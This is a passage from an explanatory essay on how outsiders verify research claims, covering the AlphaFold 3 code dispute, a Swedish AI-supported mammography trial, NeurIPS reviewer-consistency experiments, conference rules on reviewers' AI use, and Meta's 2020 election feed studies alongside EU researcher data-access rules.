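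These limits made the main claims very hard to check. At ten predictions a day, one person would have needed six weeks to work through the 428 test structures, even if the website had accepted all the molecules. For complexes of antibodies and their targets, the published accuracy came from running the model from 1,000 random starting points and taking the prediction with the highest confidence score. That was far more runs than a visitor to the website could do.

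Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, one of the reviewers of the AlphaFold 3 paper, asked for the code repeatedly during the review. He never got it, but Nature still published the paper.

Dunbrack and nine other scientists then wrote an open letter to Nature. The first version of the letter, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues' *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, went online on 11 May. They wrote that it would take months to turn the pseudocode into working code, and that nobody could then be sure the copy matched the original. The website could not make predictions for new drug-like molecules, so one of the paper's central claims was impossible to test. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought this amount of disclosure belonged in an announcement on a company website. They also accused the journal of not enforcing its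 written policies on making code available to reviewers and readers. By 16 May more than 650 people had endorsed the letter, including Benjamin Haibe-Kains, who had led the criticism of the breast cancer paper. The number later passed 1,000, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal tries to increase transparency but accepts that authors cannot always share data or code openly. Its editors consider many factors, including biosecurity (the risk that someone could use the work to cause biological harm), and then look for alternatives such as pseudocode, which reviewers can see.

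This is a general policy, given without explaining what danger the editors saw in AlphaFold 3. Biosecurity also does not explain why Dunbrack could not see the code, since reviewers handle manuscripts in confidence. A reader offered a better defence in a comment under the article, saying they would rather companies published big advances with restrictions than kept them to themselves. That preference is reasonable if a journal's only alternative is no paper at all, but in this case the company soon agreed to release more.

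After the letter had gathered over 500 signatures, authors from DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs dates the release to 11 November 2024, within the promised period. On 27 November, Nature published *Addendum*, a note about the code by Abramson, Adler and colleagues. The timing of the announcement suggests that the letter caused the change, though nobody outside the companies can be certain.

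Anyone can download the released AlphaFold 3 code and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, but it only runs a trained model and does not include what DeepMind used to train one. Researchers have to request the weights through Google's application form, *AlphaFold 3*, and may use only a copy that comes directly from the company. Google promises to answer within two or three working days but grants access "at Google's sole discretion". Academics whose requests succeed can now repeat the published tests, but a drug company cannot get the model this way for commercial use. *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, in Science News, describes an open model that outside developers have since built for the same kind of work.

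### A trial that did not depend on the code

Both disputes were about whether outsiders could check what a company had done. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a screening system needs to know whether it will find more cancers, and researchers can test that without seeing any code.

The best evidence so far comes from a Swedish trial of AI-supported reading within the national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial used commercial software, not Google's model. It included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

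For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's summary of the trial.

The researchers then waited to see which cancers screening had missed. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), a summary for doctors, gives the main results:

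| Measure | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). An earlier analysis found no increase in false alarms, and interim results showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ecancer, a cancer news site.

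The 12% fall in interval cancers is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Several headlines still presented the fall as an established benefit. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it did.

A randomised trial can establish such things about a system even when its workings are secret. Chance decides which women get AI-supported reading, so the two groups should be alike in age, health and everything else that affects cancer, apart from small random differences. If screening then detects clearly more cancers in one group, the way of reading the mammograms must be responsible, and nobody needs to know how the software calculates its score to conclude this. The result also does not rest on a test set that the developer chose, since the women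 were taking part in ordinary screening and doctors diagnosed the missed cancers later in the usual way. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial, according to Gommers and colleagues.

The trial measured the combined performance of the software, which sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists who read them. It cannot show how much each part contributed or how the software would perform alone. It also does not explain why the software missed some cancers. Sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, but the software may do worse in other countries, where populations and equipment differ.

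The trial also can't show how much good the extra detection does. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates in the table give roughly 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Together with the sensitivity figures, they imply that screening found around 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without, which fits the 29% increase in detection reported in an earlier analysis. Screening therefore found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found later, and early treatment may save those women's lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many cancers were of each kind.

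### Reproducing, inspecting and measuring

People who ask for an AI system to be "verified" may want any of three different things, and each calls for different access.

| Kind of check | What it can establish | What outsiders need | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a result | Whether others get the same numbers | The trained model or the means to rebuild it, and the test data | A flaw in the test itself |
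| Inspecting a method | Whether the developer's procedure was sound | Code, settings and details of the data | Whether the system helps anyone in practice |
| Measuring an outcome | What changes when people use the system | Use of the system, a fair comparison group and time | Why it works, and whether it will work elsewhere |

A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the test questions were in a model's training data, everyone who repeats the test will get the same inflated score, and only someone who inspects that data is likely to find out why. A fully open and reproducible model can still fail to help patients, perhaps because radiologists ignore its advice.

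The cases differ in which checks were possible. From May to November 2024, biologists could inspect a good deal of AlphaFold 3's method through the pseudocode, but could reproduce hardly any of its results. Researchers can reproduce much of what DeepSeek-R1 does but can inspect little of how it was trained, because its full training data remain private. Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted to both inspect and reproduce Google's breast cancer model. Even with everything they asked for, they would have needed a trial to learn whether it improved screening.

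Trials work well for mammography because the software performs one task and hospitals already record whether women develop cancer. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of uses and no single outcome to measure. Researchers could still run trials of particular uses, such as helping pupils learn algebra. But they could not ethically run a trial to test whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, and a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations would not show up in a trial of 100,000 people. For risks like these, outsiders have to inspect the system and test it under controlled conditions.

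Trials are also slow. The Swedish researchers published interim results in 2023 and full results in 2026, and a software company can release several new versions in that time. A hospital that installs an update is no longer using exactly the system the trial tested. To know whether the trial's result still holds, the hospital needs either new measurements or someone who is allowed to see what the company changed.

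## How consistent conference reviewers are: the NeurIPS experiments

Nature could spend months on the DeepSeek-R1 paper, but most AI research goes to conferences, which receive thousands of papers for the same deadline and decide on all of them within a few months. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most important. In 2014 it sent each paper to at least three reviewers, most of whom had four papers to read. An area chair, a senior researcher with a role much like a journal editor's, oversaw the reviews and made the decision with the organisers.

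Researchers' careers depend on which papers conferences accept, and outsiders may take acceptance as a sign that a result is sound. NeurIPS has tested twice whether a different set of reviewers would have chosen the same papers.

### Two committees for the same papers

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as the conference's programme chairs. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers at random into two groups. They split the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Each group reviewed the chosen papers independently, and each paper's authors replied to the two groups separately. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either group wanted to accept it. Four of the chosen papers dropped out during the experiment.

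Before the results came in, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The true figure was 26%. Many researchers were still shocked, because each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale and published the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

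| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% |

### What an acceptance is worth

A disagreement rate of 23% sounds tolerable, but it is low partly because both committees reject most papers. To find out how secure an acceptance is, suppose that the committees disagree on a share *d* of all papers and that each accepts a share *a*. Because they accept equal numbers, the papers that only the first committee accepts must be as numerous as those that only the second accepts. Each of these groups is therefore *d*/2 of the total. Dividing by *a* gives the share of one committee's acceptances that the other would have rejected:

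*d* / (2*a*)

In 2021, *d* was 203/882, or 0.230. The committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, so *a* was 0.227 on average. The formula gives 0.230/0.454, or about 51%.

If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same acceptance rate, *a*, they would have disagreed on 2*a*(1 − *a*), or 35%, of the papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees were about a third of the way from random selection to perfect agreement.

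Even so, the decisions carry some information. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. But different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The 2014 estimate is imprecise because it rests on only about 40 acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence put its standard error at about 8 percentage points, and their fuller analysis suggests that between 38% and a little over 60% of accepted papers would have been accepted again in a second review. The same formula gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the larger 2021 experiment, which makes it much harder to dismiss the 2014 result as bad luck.

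The 2021 organisers concluded that authors should not be too discouraged by a rejection. They also expected a conference's choices to become more arbitrary if it accepted fewer papers.

### Why the committees disagreed

Cortes and Lawrence treated each score a reviewer gave a paper as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers recognise, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed the harshness or generosity, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27. About half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

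They then simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and this amount of subjectivity. A second committee accepted just over 60% of the papers the first had accepted, which is within the margin of error of the real result. Adding reviewers made decisions more consistent, but each extra reviewer helped less. Reviewers in other fields also disagree. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 45 studies in which the scores of two reviewers of the same manuscript had an average correlation of 0.34. Reviewers agreed no better in the natural sciences than in the humanities.

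Much of this disagreement is about taste. NeurIPS reviewers judge originality and importance as well as correctness, so two committees can agree that a result is true and still disagree about whether to accept the paper. For an outsider who only wants to know whether the result is true, the 51% figure probably makes review look worse than it is. But some of the split decisions in 2021 happened because one committee found an error that the other missed. Neither experiment established how many of the papers that both committees accepted were correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

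Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. They found no correlation between review scores and citations among the 414 accepted papers, and a weak one (0.22) among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. That conclusion is a little strong, because citations measure influence rather than truth, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers, whose scores are mostly high. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

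### Checklists, code and badges

Reviewers who disagree about a paper's importance can still check whether it includes what others need to repeat the work. To make this easier, NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences have authors fill in a reproducibility checklist, which includes questions about experimental design and statistics. NeurIPS's reproducibility programme and similar efforts also ask for code, data and hyperparameters, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Reviewers with such a list might have noticed that half of the settings were missing from Google's breast cancer paper.

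Artifact review goes further because someone runs the paper's code. At IEEE Supercomputing, a computer science conference, volunteers try to repeat the results of submitted papers and award a badge to those that pass.

There is little evidence on whether checklists and reporting guidelines work. Aczel and colleagues report that checklists seem to increase the sharing of code and data, but that nobody has assessed their effect extensively. In randomised studies in medicine, reminding reviewers to apply reporting guidelines and checklists did not improve their reviews. The NeurIPS committees disagreed about as often in 2021, when the conference had a checklist, as in 2014. This doesn't show that the checklist failed, because it is meant to make papers more complete and could do so without making reviewers agree more on which papers are interesting.

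A badge is better evidence than a completed checklist because someone other than the author has produced the result, but it takes much more work. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) invites researchers to test whether papers from top conferences hold up. The challenge has run since 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, with 16 accepted papers. That is very few compared with the tens of thousands of papers that AI conferences now receive each year.

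### More papers, and reviewers who use AI

Submissions have grown much faster than the supply of reviewers. ICLR, another of the main machine-learning conferences, received 12,000 papers for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a June 2026 post by Jessica on a statistics blog, reported that ACL, a conference on language processing, had received over 17,000 papers in its latest round, up from about 10,000. It also reported that TMLR, a machine-learning journal, was getting 500 papers every 19 days instead of every 60.

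The post describes a "review death spiral" in which overloaded reviewers make more random decisions, authors therefore have more reason to submit sloppy papers and hope for luck, and the extra submissions add to the load. The 2021 experiment shows why this is tempting, since even a paper that one committee rejected had roughly a one-in-seven chance of being accepted by the other.

Some venues now limit how many papers an author can submit. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, allows 25 per author for 2027. It also allows only one paper from authors whose teams include no one experienced enough to review other submissions in return.

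Many reviewers have turned to AI for help. *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, tested the effect of allowing this. For 29% of the 23,918 papers, the authors insisted on reviews without large language models (LLMs). The other authors agreed that reviewers could use LLMs for specified tasks. The organisers picked 10% of this second group of papers at random, 1,686 in all, and banned LLMs for those too.

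Banning reviewers from using LLMs made almost no difference to scores or decisions. When reviewers could use LLMs, their reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer and were rated better by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The organisers were relieved that they did not have to correct for an unfair advantage.

This result is reassuring about fairness but is weaker evidence about quality. The organisers compared a rule allowing AI with a rule banning it, and some reviewers may not have used AI when allowed or may have used it when banned. They also compared averages over different papers. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had nearly equal acceptance rates but chose largely different papers, so AI could change many individual decisions without changing the average. If many reviewers consult the same model, they may also agree more often because they miss the same errors.

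Reviewers' use of AI can also compromise confidentiality, since an unpublished manuscript may end up with an AI company. Conferences are still working out the rules. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) promises clearer limits on reviewers' use of AI at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It also drops the conference's ban on AI-generated text in papers, provided that authors disclose the text and take full responsibility for it.

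A less contentious use of AI is to check papers before they are submitted. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives authors private feedback, which reviewers never see. In a survey after its use at ICML, 35% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments. Google staff co-wrote the announcement, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. The answers are also self-reported, though authors have little reason to invent a gap in their own proof.

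### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has made the most thorough changes. Its organisers worry that AI lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Such authors would be unable to answer basic questions after a talk. The programme committee voted for a set of experimental rules for 2027:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
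- Authors' names are visible to reviewers, and the organisers post every submission publicly.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, which only the committee and reviewers can see.
- Authors and reviewers may use LLMs but must disclose how they used them.

The rules support one another. For example, reviewers can put papers into an LLM without breaching confidentiality because the papers are public. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

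STOC received more submissions for 2027 than it expected, despite the five-paper limit. It had about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, but its public list shows 1,665. With 99 committee members, that is about 17 papers each even if only one member handles each paper. There might have been more submissions without the limit, but nobody can tell because STOC changed all the rules at once.

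Aczel and colleagues cite an experiment at another computing conference in which reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to favour famous authors, top universities and top companies. An AI company that submits a paper under its own name could benefit from the same bias.

The video tests whether authors understand their work, which is useful in a field where a paper contains its whole argument. It would be less useful for a paper that reports experiments on a private model, because an engineer could explain those experiments fluently even if the test questions had leaked into the training data.

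Anyone can read the submissions to STOC and look for mistakes, but STOC keeps the reviewers' reports confidential, according to its call for papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, as Nature now does.

### Better review, or more open research

Peer review has caught errors, including some that only one committee found in 2021. The referees of DeepSeek-R1 also drew out new information about the model's training and safety. Aczel and colleagues describe a review of 22 randomised trials, which found that adding a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts more than any other change. This suggests that review works best when someone with the right expertise has something specific to check.

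Sceptics reply that review usually changes little. Aczel and colleagues report that studies comparing preprints with their published versions typically find only minor differences. This is a fair point about the average paper, but it does not show that review is useless, since many papers may need few changes while a handful contain serious errors. These comparisons also leave out papers that were never published because reviewers found them to be wrong.

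Critics who want more than better reviewing ask for open data and code, advance registration, and continued checking after publication. With advance registration, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, so they cannot quietly drop the tests that went badly. Navaie argues that AI safety research needs such practices more than most fields because its researchers often have to show that a system will not do something dangerous. A high average score is poor evidence of that if the few failures could be catastrophic. Navaie also proposes four levels of disclosure to protect trade secrets and information that could help someone cause harm.

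In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie, who was arguing for such checks, classified all the papers alone. Still, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 28%, so such citations are unlikely to be common.

Jessica warns against turning these practices into automatic tests of quality. Software can reasonably flag fake citations or missing code. But if reviewers reward registration or successful replication for its own sake, authors will try to look rigorous and neglect exploratory research and better theory. The objection is to using registration as a score, so it could still serve as a record for readers to consult.

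A more practical weakness of continuous public checking is that somebody has to do it. Aczel and colleagues note that many preprints attract no comments. Hundreds of scientists objected to the missing AlphaFold 3 code because the paper was famous and they wanted to use the model, but an obscure paper with a serious flaw may be online for years without anyone reading it critically.

Outsiders also cannot rerun a company's experiment on a private model, but the company could still register the experiment in advance. It could publish the tests it plans to run, and the results it would find worrying, without revealing the model. Readers could then see if the final report left out a planned test, though they would still have to trust the company about the results it did publish.

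## Studying Meta's feeds: access by invitation and access by law

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on its users, register them in advance and publish the results in peer-reviewed journals. The experiments concerned the algorithms that choose and order the posts in each user's feed. Critics had blamed these algorithms for spreading false news and dividing Americans politically, but outsiders could not change users' feeds or see what was in them.

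Meta's researchers started a project to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election of November 2020. They approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more academics to work with them and Meta staff. Science and Nature published the first four of a planned 17 papers in July 2023.

### Who controlled the work

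The academics proposed the questions and the study designs. Meta had agreed to reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said that some academics had wanted to invent new features for the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta refused. The team could only switch off or rearrange features the company had already built.

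Meta also kept control of the raw data. The company and NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the data, and Meta staff wrote the code that prepared the platform's records for analysis. According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), one of the project's later papers, the academics reviewed and approved that code, and both sides analysed the results. The academics never had individual users' raw data on their own computers, but they could watch on a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran the code. For statistics on all American users, they received only aggregated figures.

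Meta paid the participants and covered the costs of recruitment and data collection. The academics took no money from the company for their work. Tucker called this rule "crucial to our independence" in a Bloomberg report on the launch by Kurt Wagner (2020). Foundations and universities paid for research assistants and for time off teaching. The rule applied only to this project. In the disclosures accompanying the advertising paper, six of the academics, including Stroud and Tucker, report direct research funding from Meta, and Stroud also reports paid consulting for the company.

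The academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that Meta could not block any results and had publicly agreed not to require approval before publication. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Under the agreement, Meta employees outside the research team could not see results until a few weeks before the first papers appeared.

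Other researchers can now check some of the work. The team deposited data without names or other direct identifiers in an archive at the University of Michigan. The archive's staff vet applications, so Meta cannot turn a critic away. Applicants need approval from their university's ethics board and may use the data only to study elections or check the findings. Approved researchers work in a virtual enclave, a remote workspace that the archive controls. They can redo the statistics, but they start from data that Meta prepared.

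### What happened when the feeds changed

The team ran its main experiments on people who had agreed to take part. It randomly assigned them to a changed feed or the normal one, recorded what they saw and surveyed their political views. The results in the table come from the academics' own summary and papers. Two sample sizes come from press accounts: Columbia Journalism Review for the first experiment and Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, for the second.

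| Change to the feed | Participants | What they saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, in place of the algorithm's ranking | More than 20,000 on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram | On Facebook, 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, 15.2% more political content and 43% less uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
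| No reshared posts | Drawn from 193,880 users who had consented | 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources; less than half as much political news | No significant change in polarisation, but less knowledge of the news |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Such posts made up 36.2% of the feed instead of 53.7% | No measurable effect on eight attitudes |
| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | No political advertisements for six weeks | No detectable change in polarisation, knowledge or turnout |

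Changing the algorithm changed what people did on the platforms. Participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the normal-feed group. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to react to the ones they did see.

The changes had little or no effect on political opinions. In the like-minded experiment, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight main measures. A shift of that size would move someone from the exact middle of a bell-shaped scale to about the 55th percentile, so the result is much more informative than a small study that finds no effect. Iyer also describes an experiment with 19,857 participants on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, some of whom switched off their accounts for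 the last six weeks of the campaign, again with effects on polarisation close to zero. A more recent paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), also reports no effect on attitudes.

These results do not show that social media leave politics unharmed. Most participants had used Facebook for years before the experiments began, and three months may be too short to undo any effect it had already had on their opinions. People's minds are also hard to change during an election campaign. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts rather than increasing them for ethical reasons, and they point out that an increase might have had a larger effect. People with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm ranked. An experiment on individuals also can't show how a society would change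 if everybody's feed changed at once.

The project also measured what Americans see on Facebook, which outsiders had no good way to do before. Among the platform's 231 million monthly users in the United States, the median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. News made up less than 7% of what the median user saw. Of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, though such links were a very small part of the total. Meta did not stop the team from publishing this last finding, which was unflattering to the platform.

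### Independence by permission

Wagner attended about 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. He concluded in Science that the team had done rigorous, ethical and carefully checked work, but that the project should not be a model for future collaborations. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

Wagner was concerned partly because the academics could only ask for data they knew existed. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One group of academics wanted data on who was connected to whom on Facebook, and Meta told them they could not have it. After Science had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said the company could have provided network data, since another paper in the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something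 back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

He was also troubled by the order in which the papers appeared. *Does social media polarize voters?*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reports that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and pushed to finish them first. The first headlines were therefore largely about how little Facebook mattered. An innocent explanation is that experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's larger descriptive studies and easier to place in a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order, but Meta could still benefit from it without altering any paper.

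Meta could also interpret the results as it liked. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, said the results added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that hardly anyone serious had claimed those features were the only cause, and the journal Science also disputed Clegg's interpretation. Stroud and Tucker did persuade Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers.

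People involved in the project shared some of Wagner's criticism. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that they praised the value of the data but warned against basing future collaborations on the same arrangement. They have been less willing to accept that Meta influenced the science. When other researchers wrote that studies like theirs had given industry partners control over how to code variables, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both taken part in the project, strongly disagreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies should not have so much power over access to data, but rejected the suggestion that the research served to clear the platforms of blame.

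*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues did use an internal Facebook classifier to decide who was liberal or conservative. They validated it against participants' own descriptions of their politics and set the cut-off points themselves, so "control" overstates Meta's role. But if the classifier made systematic mistakes, the academics could have found them only through the checks they thought to run.

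### The emergency changes of November 2020

The most serious criticism concerns changes Meta made to Facebook's news feed while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures and intended to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, but Guess and colleagues' paper on it did not report the changes.

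This matters because the experiment compared the chronological feed with the algorithm as it was during those months. If Meta had temporarily made the algorithm better at hiding untrustworthy sources, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison. Readers would credit the ordinary algorithm with a benefit that came partly from emergency measures.

Bagchi and colleagues looked for signs of this in a separate dataset that Meta had shared with researchers, which recorded how often users viewed links to different news sites. They found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The table shows the same difference as a 68.8% increase in the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues concluded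 that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of this difference.

A rough calculation shows how much. If the level of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the level in the algorithmic feed was 59. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's level by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic level without them would have been 59/0.76, or about 78, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. But the drop coincided with only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes had no effect on the other 40 days, they lowered the average by about 13%, so without them the level would have been about 68 and the gap 32%.

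On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The calculation is only illustrative, because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and nobody outside Meta knows when most of the changes began and ended. Bagchi and colleagues add that false claims may have surged after the election, in which case the 24% figure understates the effect of the changes.

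The random assignment remains valid despite the criticism, and Guess and colleagues correctly measured the difference between two feeds in the autumn of 2020. But that difference might not be the same in an ordinary month, when a chronological feed might change polarisation. The same doubt applies to the like-minded experiment, which ran on the same dates, although both of its groups used an algorithmic feed.

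Science responded with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, said that the paper didn't need a correction but that anyone who looked it up should learn of the concerns, particularly with another election approaching. His comments appeared in a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study.

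If Meta's answer is correct, Guess and colleagues are partly to blame, because their paper did not tell readers about the changes. They had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but that general caution does not replace reporting that the system had changed during the experiment. The referees could have asked about the changes, since a congressional committee had already investigated Meta's emergency measures in its inquiry into the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

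Registering the analysis plan in advance did not help either. It held the academics to the plan, but Meta could still change its algorithm without keeping a public record. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its system to look better. They do not claim that Meta did so, and the company had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud. Evaluators of AI models have had the same difficulty when a developer changed a model halfway through their tests.

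Outsiders could catch the problem because Meta had also supplied a second dataset outside the project. As of September 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

### A legal right to data

Bagchi and colleagues hoped that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act would make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill. Article 40 of the Act gives approved academics, called "vetted researchers", a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules on this right took effect on 29 October 2025.

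To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, such as a university, and be independent of commercial interests. They must disclose who funds the work, show that they need the data they request, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must also help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights, or assess what platforms do about them. As designed, the 2020 project would have failed this last requirement because it was about an American election.

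An application goes through a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator:

1. The researchers submit a description of the project, the data they need and their security measures. They can apply to the regulator in the platform's home country or in their own. For Meta, the home regulator is Ireland's.
2. A regulator in the researchers' own country can make an initial assessment, but the platform's home regulator takes the final decision.
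3. If that regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
5. The platform provides the data in the way the request specifies.

A platform can ask for changes on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. According to the Act's preamble, commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research requires. Under Article 40, Meta would have to give the regulator a reason and offer an alternative, whereas in 2020 it could simply tell the academics that network data were unavailable.

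In return for access, researchers must show that they can protect personal data and keep confidential material secret, and explain how. For sensitive data, the regulator can require them to work in a secure environment instead of receiving a copy. The video site Dailymotion has tried a method that doesn't let researchers see the data at all. The regulator can withdraw access from researchers who no longer meet the conditions, after giving them a chance to respond.

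The right addresses several of Wagner's complaints. Researchers choose their own questions and the order in which they work on them, and they can ask for individual-level data if the project needs them. The detailed rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so applicants know what exists. The rules list changelogs among the documents that should accompany the data. Readers of Guess and colleagues' paper would have learned from a good changelog what Meta did to the feed in November 2020.

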